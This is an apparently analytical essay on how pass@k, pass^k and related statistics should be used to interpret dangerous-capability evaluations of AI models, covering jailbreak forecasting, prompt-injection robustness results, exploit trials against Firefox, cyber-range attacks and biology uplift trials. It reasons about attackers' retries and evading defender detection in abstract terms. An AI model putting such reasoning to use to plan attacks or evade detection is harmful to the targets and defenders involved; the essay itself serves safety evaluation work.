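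In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been far off.

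The direction of the errors matters for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the Gumbel-tail method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

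All the prompts in each forecast came from the same source, and nobody adapted them to the model's answers. A real attacker would adapt them, so these forecasts suit ordinary large-scale use better than attacks by a determined adversary. Later work has extended the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) first estimates each prompt's risk and then applies the same branch of statistics to unseen prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the Gumbel-tail method on agents and trains them so that a small test better predicts their worst failures.

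### When tries depend on each other

The upper limit on pass@k assumes that each try starts fresh, so an attacker who learns from failure can exceed it. Suppose a model has found five leaked passwords, one of which works. If it picks at random every time, it has a 67% chance of finding the working password within five tries. If it crosses off each password that fails, it will always find the working one within five tries. When an attacker can learn from failure, pass@1 sets no upper limit on pass@k. For example, a first try with a 1% chance of success might reveal enough to guarantee success on the second, making pass@2 100%. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such cases from their method, including agents that repair their code after seeing an error and attackers who revise a prompt after a refusal.

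Dependence can also make a result look broader than it is. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in Firefox 147. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found crashes in 50 categories. In each trial, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview all of these crashes and told it to start with one category. It ran five trials per category, for 250 in total. The model had to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere, which required running its own code outside the limits of the browser's JavaScript. Each trial scored 1 for full success and 0.5 for partial control. The test environment left out the browser's sandbox and other defences.

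Almost every successful trial used the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from, so the 250 trials, though run separately, did not test 50 separate flaws. Suppose a model succeeded in half of its trials in every category, always through the same two bugs. Someone who treated the categories as 50 tasks would calculate a pass@5 of 97% and might conclude that the model could exploit about 48 flaws, even though it had exploited only two.

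Fixing the bugs would also end all the successes at once. Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148, and those exploits would not work there however many more times they were tried. The evidence about the next version of the browser consists of a few exploitable bugs, and running 2,500 trials instead of 250 would add little to it.

Anthropic removed the two bugs and repeated the test. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and across the two versions of the test it exploited four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The number of distinct bugs is a better measure of the breadth of a model's skill than its success rate is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without the two bugs. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two best bugs but could not exploit them, and that it did better once it had to look for other bugs. A model's chance of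 success therefore depends on which other options it has, as well as on the bugs it can exploit.

A success rate is hard to convert when successes are rare, as they were for Opus 4.6. Before Anthropic turned the exercise into a formal test, the model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, the rate was 0.7%, and 250 independent tries at that rate would have an 81% chance of at least one success. With only two successes, however, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.08% to 2.4%, so the chance for 250 tries could be anywhere from 18% to nearly 100%. Opus 4.6 could also exploit only one of the bugs in the later test, so a patch for that bug might have reduced its chance to zero.

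### Which conversions are sound

How far a reader can go depends mainly on what the developer has published.

| Published result | Score wanted | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and runs for each task | k no larger than the number of runs | An unbiased estimate of pass@k or pass^k |
| Successes and runs for each task | A larger k | A range, or a forecast that depends on an assumed spread of difficulty |
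| Two scores from the same runs, such as pass@1 and pass@10 | A similar k | Usually a narrow range |
| One score and its k | Any other k | A range, often very wide |
| One score without its k | Any other k | Nothing |
| Scores from attempts with different time limits, tools or safeguards | Either score in the other set-up | Nothing |

Every row except the last two also requires the tries to be independent. The last row applies even if the values of k match, because a longer attempt or a better tool changes p.

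Published results often fall in the lower half of the table. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises many papers on agents for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run, and for rarely stating how many runs they used. The spread of p across tasks can't be estimated from a single run per task, since a model that always solves the same half of the tasks and one that solves each task half the time both produce about as many successes as failures. A second run begins to separate them, because the first model will succeed twice on half the tasks and the second on only about a quarter.

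Two scores together can set a minimum for an unreported k. Irregular reported that Sol succeeded in 27% of its runs on the ten scenarios of CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI's card for Astra adds that Sol solved six of them at least once. If every scenario had the same number of runs, that number must be at least three, because with only one or two runs each, solving six scenarios would give an average of at least 30%. The upper limit on k is still unknown, so nobody can say what Sol's score would be in ten tries.

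A range may be enough for a developer to make a decision about safeguards. If a model's tries are independent and its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@12 cannot be above 46%, so it is below a 50% threshold however its successes are spread. With a pass@1 of 10%, its pass@12 could be anywhere from 10% to 72%, so the developer would have to run the other 11 tries.

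## Weighing the cost of a failed try

A pass@12 score gives full credit for 11 failures followed by one success. That makes sense if failures hardly matter to the attacker, which requires that a retry is inexpensive and quick, that the attacker can clearly tell whether it worked, and that a failure has no harmful consequences for them. Cost per success, the measure Irregular proposed, covers only the first condition, expense.

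### Working offline and attacking a watched system

Someone who tests a program on their own machine meets all four conditions. Each run costs a few dollars in computing, many can run at once, the program either works or doesn't, and nobody else sees the failures. If each run has a 5% chance of success, 100 runs have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success. Pass@k with a large k describes this kind of work well, as long as the attacker's test machine behaves like the real target.

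Failed tries are much riskier for an intruder on someone else's network, because failed logins and crashed programs leave records. A defender who reads them can change passwords, fix the flaw or disconnect the machine. OpenAI used this risk to justify scoring CVE-Bench on single tries.

Many attacks combine the two kinds of work. Suppose an attacker builds a tool offline, with a 5% chance of success per try, and the finished tool has a 60% chance of working against the real target. With 100 offline tries and one real use, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time. A tester who treated the whole attack as a single task would measure a 3% success rate per try and a pass@100 of 95%. The 95% figure is far too high because it assumes the attacker can use the tool on the target up to 100 times.

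### The chance of success before detection

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and a defender notices each failed try with probability d and shuts the attacker out. A try can then end in three ways:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and the defender notices, with probability (1 − p)d. The attack is over.
- It fails and nobody notices, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The attacker is back at the start and can try again.

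Let S be the chance that the attacker succeeds before the defender notices a failure. After an unnoticed failure, the attacker's chance is S again, so

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

When p is 10%, S is 100% if the defender never notices a failure, about 53% if the defender notices one failure in ten, and 18% if the defender notices half of the failures.

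| Chance of success per try (p) | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | almost 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

In the outer columns, S equals pass@1 when d is 100%, because the attacker gets only one try, and pass@k with unlimited tries when d is zero. Most real targets fall between these extremes. When p is 10% and the defender notices one failure in ten, the attacker has about the same chance of success as with seven tries and no risk of being noticed. If the defender notices half of the failures, the chance is about the same as with two such tries.

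When success is rare, the equivalent number of tries with no penalty for failure is close to 1/d, where d is the chance that defenders notice a failed try. Pass@12 on very hard tasks therefore roughly describes an attack on a target whose defenders notice one failure in 12. Justifying 12 tries this way would require evidence about how often real defenders notice failures.

For a benchmark, a tester has to apply the formula to each task and average the results. On the invented benchmark from the beginning, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, the average is 71% when d is 10% and 50% when d is 50%, compared with 79% for pass@10 and 42% for pass@1.

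The formula also shows that greater reliability raises an attacker's chance of eventual success only if some failures are noticed. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version completed it in six of ten. If those were the true success rates and failures went unnoticed, both versions would always get through eventually. If a defender noticed half of all failures, the older version would succeed 46% of the time and the newer one 75%.

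### What the formula assumes

Neither AISI's ranges nor OpenAI's had active defenders, so their results can be used to estimate p but not d. Active defenders would probably also lower p, since they can interrupt an attack that would otherwise have worked. Irregular's tests of evading detection come closer to estimating d, but they measure how often a model completes evasion exercises, not how often a defender would notice its failures.

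The formula holds p and d constant. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than it predicts, and so will a defender who grows more suspicious with each odd event, because d then rises with every try.

It also assumes that a successful try goes unnoticed until the harm is done. If defenders notice and stop successful tries as often as they notice failures, the attacker's chance falls from S to S × (1 − d). With p at 10% and d at 50%, it drops from 18% to 9%.

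The formula puts no limit on the number of tries, but attackers run out of money and time. With p and d both at 10%, a limit of ten tries lowers the chance of success from 53% to 46%. Pass@10, which ignores detection, would be 65%, or 19 points higher.

Finally, the assumption that detection ends the attack for good is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get into one particular network, but a criminal who would be satisfied with any victim can move on. If the chance of success before detection is 18% at each target, and the targets don't warn each other, ten separate targets give an 87% chance of at least one success.

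### Why physical tries cost more

Retrying a failed laboratory step usually uses up more materials, and the result may take days or weeks to appear. A developer can run 12 copies of a model overnight, but one person doing 12 two-week experiments in a row would need almost half a year. Running the experiments in parallel requires more people, space and equipment. The work also takes manual skill, which a second set of instructions may not provide.

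Repeated work also adds risk, since each new purchase could make a supplier suspicious and each session with a dangerous substance could cause an accident. The detection formula applies here too, with d as the chance that a failed try leads to discovery or injury.

The cause of a failure is also harder to find. A program that crashes often leaves an error message, whereas a failed experiment may produce nothing. Wrong instructions, bad materials and a mistake by the person can all look the same. If the instructions contain an error that guarantees failure, p is zero and repeating them carefully will never work.

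### How many fatal errors a written plan contains

In a trial for the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gave biologists up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The biologists had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. The graders' checklist included 18 critical-failure gates, each for an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail.

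The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol in each group had two. Ten participants in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, although they had four days and the later groups had three. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent, without a human partner, averaged 4.0. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and Anthropic stressed that even a perfect one would be difficult to carry out.

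These results matter for retries because a team has to find every fatal error before its protocol can work. Suppose each failed experiment reveals exactly one error, which the team then corrects. A protocol with four errors would fail four times before it worked, and one with two errors would fail twice. If each experiment took a month, starting with the better protocol would save two months. If failures revealed nothing, neither protocol would ever work.

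Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if participants using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the gates. It based this threshold on the average participant because the task concerned a known, published procedure. For another trial in the same card, in which ten biologists had to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, a single participant would have been enough if graders judged the plan both credible and substantially improved by the model. No plan met that standard.

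The average can hide one dangerous result. If one of the 12 Mythos Preview protocols had been flawless and the other 11 had averaged 4.7 critical failures, the average would still have been 4.3. Anthropic avoided this by also reporting the best protocol.

A rough calculation of the gap between the two rules assumes that every gate has the same chance of failure and that failures are independent, which real protocols won't satisfy exactly. On these assumptions, participants averaging 1.8 critical failures per protocol would each have about a 15% chance of writing a flawless one, and a group of 12 would have an 86% chance of producing at least one. A rule that required only one flawless protocol from 12 people would have an even chance of being met at an average of about 2.7 critical failures. It would therefore give an earlier warning, but it would depend more on luck and on the number of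 people in the trial.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work by hand. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five harmless exercises that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it in a summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in the field.

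The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core exercises: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Exercise | Completed, internet only | Completed, with AI | Median tries, internet only | Median tries, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
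| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The clearest benefit came in growing cells, where the AI group finished about six days earlier on average and needed fewer tries. The difference in completion rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (80% versus 63%).

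The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five exercises, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

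Participants could try each exercise as often as the eight weeks allowed, so the trial resembled pass@k with a time limit rather than unlimited tries. They had less time for some exercises, because they had to grow cells successfully before they could start producing the virus, and the RNA exercise did not open until session 23 of 39.

The medians for the three hardest exercises cover only people who eventually succeeded, so a median of two tries doesn't mean that two tries are usually enough. More than 80% of participants never completed each of these exercises. Every novice may have had a small chance per try and little time. With a 6% chance and three tries each, about 17% would succeed, and their median would be two tries. Alternatively, one novice in six might have had a 40% chance per try and the rest none, which would produce much the same figures. Another eight weeks would have produced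 many more successes in the first case but hardly any in the second.

Retrying was also easier and less risky in the trial than it would be for someone working in secret. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants could have their assembled DNA checked within a day. Participants lost time when a try failed, but they did not risk being discovered.

AI makes a much bigger difference when novices only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it on the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Experts average 22.1% on that test. METR (2026) notes that before the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score on written questions is therefore weak evidence that a novice will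 succeed in the laboratory.

### What happened on the second try

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial that allowed exactly two tries. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, each had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

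| Group | Finished on the first try | Finished within two tries | Protein confirmed by laboratory analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Internet and o1 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The number of tries changes how helpful the AI appears. The gap between the groups is 40 percentage points after one try and 20 after two. With five people per group, either gap could easily be due to chance. (The text of the study mentions only one extra success in the internet group, but its table of individual results shows two, which fits the total of three.)

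These second tries were not independent of the first. An expert gave participants brief guidance when they got stuck, and two people in the internet group appear to have resumed at the second day of the procedure instead of starting over. Using the two-try results to estimate how a novice would do alone would therefore credit the novice or the AI with some of the expert's help.

The last column shows why a clear sign of success matters. Seven participants finished all three days with bacteria that had grown as expected, but laboratory analysis found the protein in only five of the seven samples. Without that analysis, the other two participants would have thought they had succeeded and stopped trying.

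Romero-Severson and colleagues also considered how likely an attacker would be to give up after a failure, and used 1% as an example for a highly dedicated attacker. The detection formula also works here if d is the chance of giving up. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per try and a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would eventually succeed 92% of the time. With a 1% chance of success per try, that falls to about 50%. Both figures assume that nothing else stops the attacker and that the chance of success per try is never zero.

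### When AI makes a failed try more useful

AI advice could weaken the case for strict counts in biology by helping people learn more from each failure. Suppose someone has time for three experiments. If each has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 27%. If good advice after each failure raises the chance of success to 20% on the second try and 40% on the third, the chance of at least one success rises to 57%, about the same as eight tries at 10% each.

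A later study of the eight-week trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, November 2026), supports part of this argument. It examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, looking closely at the DNA exercise, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones.

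Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last try, and 12 people completed the exercise. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. People who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work, so 41% could be too high for people who chose incorrectly. Still, many of the failures probably came from incorrect choices that better advice could have prevented. Repeating the work carefully would not have fixed those failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made.

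The UK AI Security Institute has found larger benefits. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as almost five times more likely, but odds and probabilities are different. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the share. Transformer also reports that the institute's internal studies found novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

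Advice on failed experiments is the most relevant kind of help here. UK AISI found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks that test a related skill, interpreting raw experimental data, because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

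Bad advice can have the opposite effect, because a wrong explanation can misdirect the next try. In the eight-week trial, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, and those who used it more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models in that trial are more than a year old, and no randomised laboratory trial described here used a model from 2026.

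To test whether AI makes failures more informative, evaluators could give the model the record of a failed experiment, ask for the most likely cause and the next step, and check whether people who follow the advice need fewer tries. Raising k on written questions would not measure this, because the model isn't told what went wrong on earlier attempts.

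## Measuring whether a model succeeds every time

When one failure can end an attack, an attacker needs a model that works on every try. Pass^k measures this as the expected share of tasks that a model solves in all k attempts.

Yao and colleagues introduced the score in 2024 with τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated shop and airline customers. A program checks whether the database ends up in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer all the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If the tasks had all been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and only sometimes or never on others.

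### The estimator

If a model succeeds c times in n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The table shows the calculation for a task with 14 successes in 16 runs.

| k | Groups of k runs | Groups with only successes | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
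| 4 | 1,820 | 1,001 | 55.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 12,870 | 3,003 | 23.3% | 100% |

Pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures every group of four must include a success. Estimating the chance that all eight attempts succeed by raising 14/16 to the eighth power gives 34% instead of 23%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, while the corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives estimates that are too low.

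A single run can change the estimate a lot. With 15 successes instead of 14, pass^8 would be 50%, and with 13 it would be 10%. If a model's true success rate on a task is 90%, the standard deviation of its measured pass^8 after 16 runs is about 31 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for pass@1. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, rankings based on pass^k took more runs to stabilize than rankings based on the plain average. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes much of this noise, but the average over a cyber range with ten scenarios would still have a standard error of about ten points.

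### Requiring most runs to succeed

When k is 16, a task scores zero under pass^k whether the model fails one of the 16 runs or all of them. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more flexible score, G-Pass@k, which requires a chosen share of the k runs, written τ, to succeed. G-Pass@k equals pass^k when τ is 1, because every run must succeed, and equals pass@k when τ is close to zero, because one success is enough.

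For the task with 14 successes in 16 runs, G-Pass@8 is 100% if six of the eight runs must succeed, 77% if seven must, and 23% if all eight must. A tester could set τ based on how many failures an attacker can tolerate.

Liu and colleagues ran each of their mathematics questions 48 times, calculated G-Pass@16, and compared it with the model's accuracy at temperature zero, where it gives its most likely answer. At temperature zero, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, had almost the same accuracy, at 41.6% and 40.3%. When all 16 answers had to be right, Mistral Large scored 32.9% and Llama 19.1%. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the comparison, fell from 81.1% to 69.5%.

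### Attacks that depend on repeated success

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes AI hacking agents as capable but unreliable because, in the experiments it reviews, the same agent found different flaws when it attacked the same system several times. Running the agent again costs more and may reveal an attack that has to stay hidden.

Some large campaigns can succeed without a high pass^k. Someone who uses a model with a 50% success rate against 100 unconnected companies can expect about 50 break-ins, and only needs to know that average. Pass^k matters when one failure makes the attacker lose the remaining targets, for example because the first company to notice warns the others. The expected number of break-ins before the first failure is then pass^1 + pass^2 + … + pass^k, where k is the number of targets.

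| Success rate per target | Expected break-ins at eight targets, no warnings | Expected break-ins if the first failure ends the campaign | Chance of breaking into all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 7.2 | 5.1 | 43% |

Warnings reduce the number of victims by three-quarters for the less reliable model and by less than a third for the more reliable one. The last column applies to an attack that works only if it succeeds against every target, such as one that must disable a system and all of its backups.

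### Long chains and recovery

The same multiplication applies to a single attack with many steps. An attack on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network has 32 steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake ends the attack, it completes all 32 steps in about 52% of its runs (0.98^32).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reverses this calculation to find how long a task a model can complete. If the model has a constant success rate p per step and never corrects its mistakes, it finishes a share s of its runs when the task is ln(s)/ln(p) steps long. A model that is right 98% of the time has an even chance of finishing about 34 steps, and one that is right 99% of the time has the same chance of finishing about 69. The one-point gain would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of attack the model can complete half the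 time.

However, the same paper found that real models do not keep a constant success rate over a long task and may correct their own mistakes. The 52% figure is too high if the rate falls during the run, but it may be far too low if the model can recover from mistakes, as the next table shows for 32 steps.

| Success rate per try at a step | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
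|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% | almost 100% |

A model that fails 20% of its tries but can retry each step twice finishes more often than one that fails 2% and can't retry. To recover, the model must notice its mistake, and the mistake must leave the step open to another try. A mistyped command usually leaves it open, but a crashed server or a locked account may not. A retry that works on an undefended test network could also alert someone on a real one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats recoverability as a separate quality from consistency, to be measured in any system that acts on the outside world.

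A tester cannot work out the success rate of a whole attack from scores on its parts, because steps differ in difficulty and models can recover from some mistakes. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a study in which agents averaged 0.41 on the separate stages of an attack, while fully autonomous agents completed less than 6% of attacks from start to finish.

It is safer to work backwards from the results of complete attacks. One version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, and another did so in six of ten. If all the steps were equally hard, those results would correspond to success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step, counting any recovery from errors. On that assumption, an improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the completion rate.

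### Why pass@1 is an incomplete measure of consistency

In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI lists CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of web application flaws, as the test of "consistency in operations" and scores it by pass@1. But a model can get a pass@1 of 50% by always exploiting the same half of the flaws or by exploiting every flaw half of the time. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, can be anywhere from pass@1 to the power of k up to pass@1, so pass@1 is a much better indicator of consistency when it is close to 100%.

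| pass@1 | Possible pass^3 | Possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% to 50% | 0.4% to 50% |
| 80% | 51% to 80% | 17% to 80% |
| 95% | 86% to 95% | 66% to 95% |
| 99% | 97% to 99% | 92% to 99% |

OpenAI wanted consistency because of the cost of an attack and the risk that defenders would notice many attempts. Pass@1 is a good measure for both concerns if the attacker tries each target only once. At a pass@1 of 50%, that attacker pays for two tries per break-in on average, and one of them is a failure that defenders could notice. This is true whether the successes are spread evenly across targets or concentrated on some of them.

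Pass@1 works less well for an attacker who can practise offline and then attack only systems with flaws that the model always exploits, because it does not show whether any such flaws exist. It usefully measures how many break-ins a model produces per try, but OpenAI's word "consistently" implies more than that.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a measure that separates consistency from average success. The measure is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the model's success rate on each task. A task that a model always solves or never solves scores 1, and a task that it solves half of the time scores 0. The two models with a pass@1 of 50% would therefore score 1 and 0. A model that fails every task would also score 1, so the measure needs to be reported with the average success rate. It also needs many runs per task. With three, a model that solves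 every task half of the time would score about 0.33 instead of 0, and with one, every model scores 1.

Pass^k is still an average over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that it does not show how reliability changes on individual tasks, and uses paired statistical tests on repeated runs to detect those changes. A new model could have the same pass^8 as its predecessor even if it had become dependable at one kind of attack and erratic at another. Someone deciding which safeguards to strengthen would want to know about both changes.

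### The gap in current models

The best recent evidence on consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 very easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all four variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

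This score is stricter than ordinary pass^4, which repeats an identical task. Part of the drop may come from variants that a model always gets wrong because it lacks the ability, not because of bad luck. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so failures are more common here than on easy questions in general.

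The consistency score is easy to misread as the share of answers a model gets right. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer, with 92.4%, and says that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. That figure is the share of families on which the model fell short. The top five models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, gave wrong answers only about 2% to 4% of the time.

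Hacking tests also show large gaps between succeeding on one try and succeeding on every try. The penetration-testing survey reports an experiment that repeated one attack scenario 100 times with each of several agents, whose success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. Because this was a single task, the chance of repeated success can be calculated exactly from these rates, and even the best agent would succeed eight times in a row only about 27% of the time.

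In results that OpenAI published from the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Its success rates on the ten scenarios therefore add up to about 5.9. Six scenarios solved on every try would add up to 6, so Astra can have succeeded every time on at most five scenarios, and possibly on none. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 27%, the limit is two.

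### Safeguards that must hold every time

OpenAI uses an every-time score when it tests a model's defences. In one test in the Astra card, automated attackers try to get harmful help from the model in conversation, adjusting their approach to its answers. If the attackers get n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe assistance in all of them. This is pass^n with the model as defender, and subtracting it from 100% gives the attackers' pass@n.

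A hacking model gets credit if any of its n tries succeeds, while a defending model gets credit only if it succeeds on all n. Both rules lean towards caution in the same way, because each gives the attacker n tries and counts the attack as successful if any one of them works.

Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, reported how often attacks succeeded. It used 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore resisted all 15 attempts 91.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 73.0% of the time.

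For its own prompt injection test, OpenAI averaged over single queries instead, and reported that robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, the defence would hold through 15 attacks about 97% of the time, but through 1,000 attacks only about 12% of the time. The 99.79% is not directly comparable with Gray Swan's results, which are for 15 tries rather than one and use a different set of attacks.

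No developer appears to have published a pass^k score for a hazard benchmark. Anthropic came closest with Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench, which implies a pass^10 of 100%, though Anthropic presented it as an average over single tries. OpenAI could calculate pass^k scores from runs it has already done. It ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times for GPT-5.2, which is enough for pass^12, and each CVE-Bench challenge three times for GPT-5.6, which is enough for pass^3.

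## Choosing an attempt count for a worst-case question

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it can rule out anyone causing serious harm with the model's help, and whether someone planning such harm could rely on the model. The answers can differ. If a model completes an attack in one run out of 50, the developer can't rule the attack out, but an attacker couldn't rely on the model to complete it.

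### Ruling out and relying on

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer could argue that a model lacks a dangerous hacking ability. They call this an inability argument because it claims that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. The developer picks a threat, such as a non-expert attacking critical infrastructure, then chooses test tasks that resemble it and sets a threshold. The argument holds only if a score below the threshold means the threat is of no concern. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the same kind of argument for a system that many people can use in an open-ended way.

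A large k suits an inability argument because it makes a low score more informative. A model with a 5% chance of success per try will fail a single try 95% of the time, 12 tries in a row 54% of the time and 100 tries in a row less than 1% of the time. A high pass@100 is much less informative, since a 5% success rate is enough to produce one. The reverse holds for pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed. A high pass^k shows that an attacker could depend on the model, while a low one does little to rule out an attack that needs only one success.

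Irregular's comments on two models illustrate the difference. Irregular wrote that GPT-5 fell short of being a "dependable offensive security tool", which is a judgement about whether users could rely on it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that success rates on the FrontierCyber test were still low, but each solved challenge was a real break-in to a current, commonly used system. Anyone hoping to rule out such break-ins would need to know about even rare successes.

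Both arguments have exceptions. Pass@1 understates the danger when attackers can test the model's work before using it, and pass@k with a large k overstates the danger when they can't tell which attempts succeeded.

Anthropic's 2023 policy used both standards. As an example of a model at the lower safety level, it gave one that provides information about bioweapons "too unreliably to be useful in practice". But it counted an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because developers could probably raise that rate. They might also be able to make unreliable biology advice more reliable.

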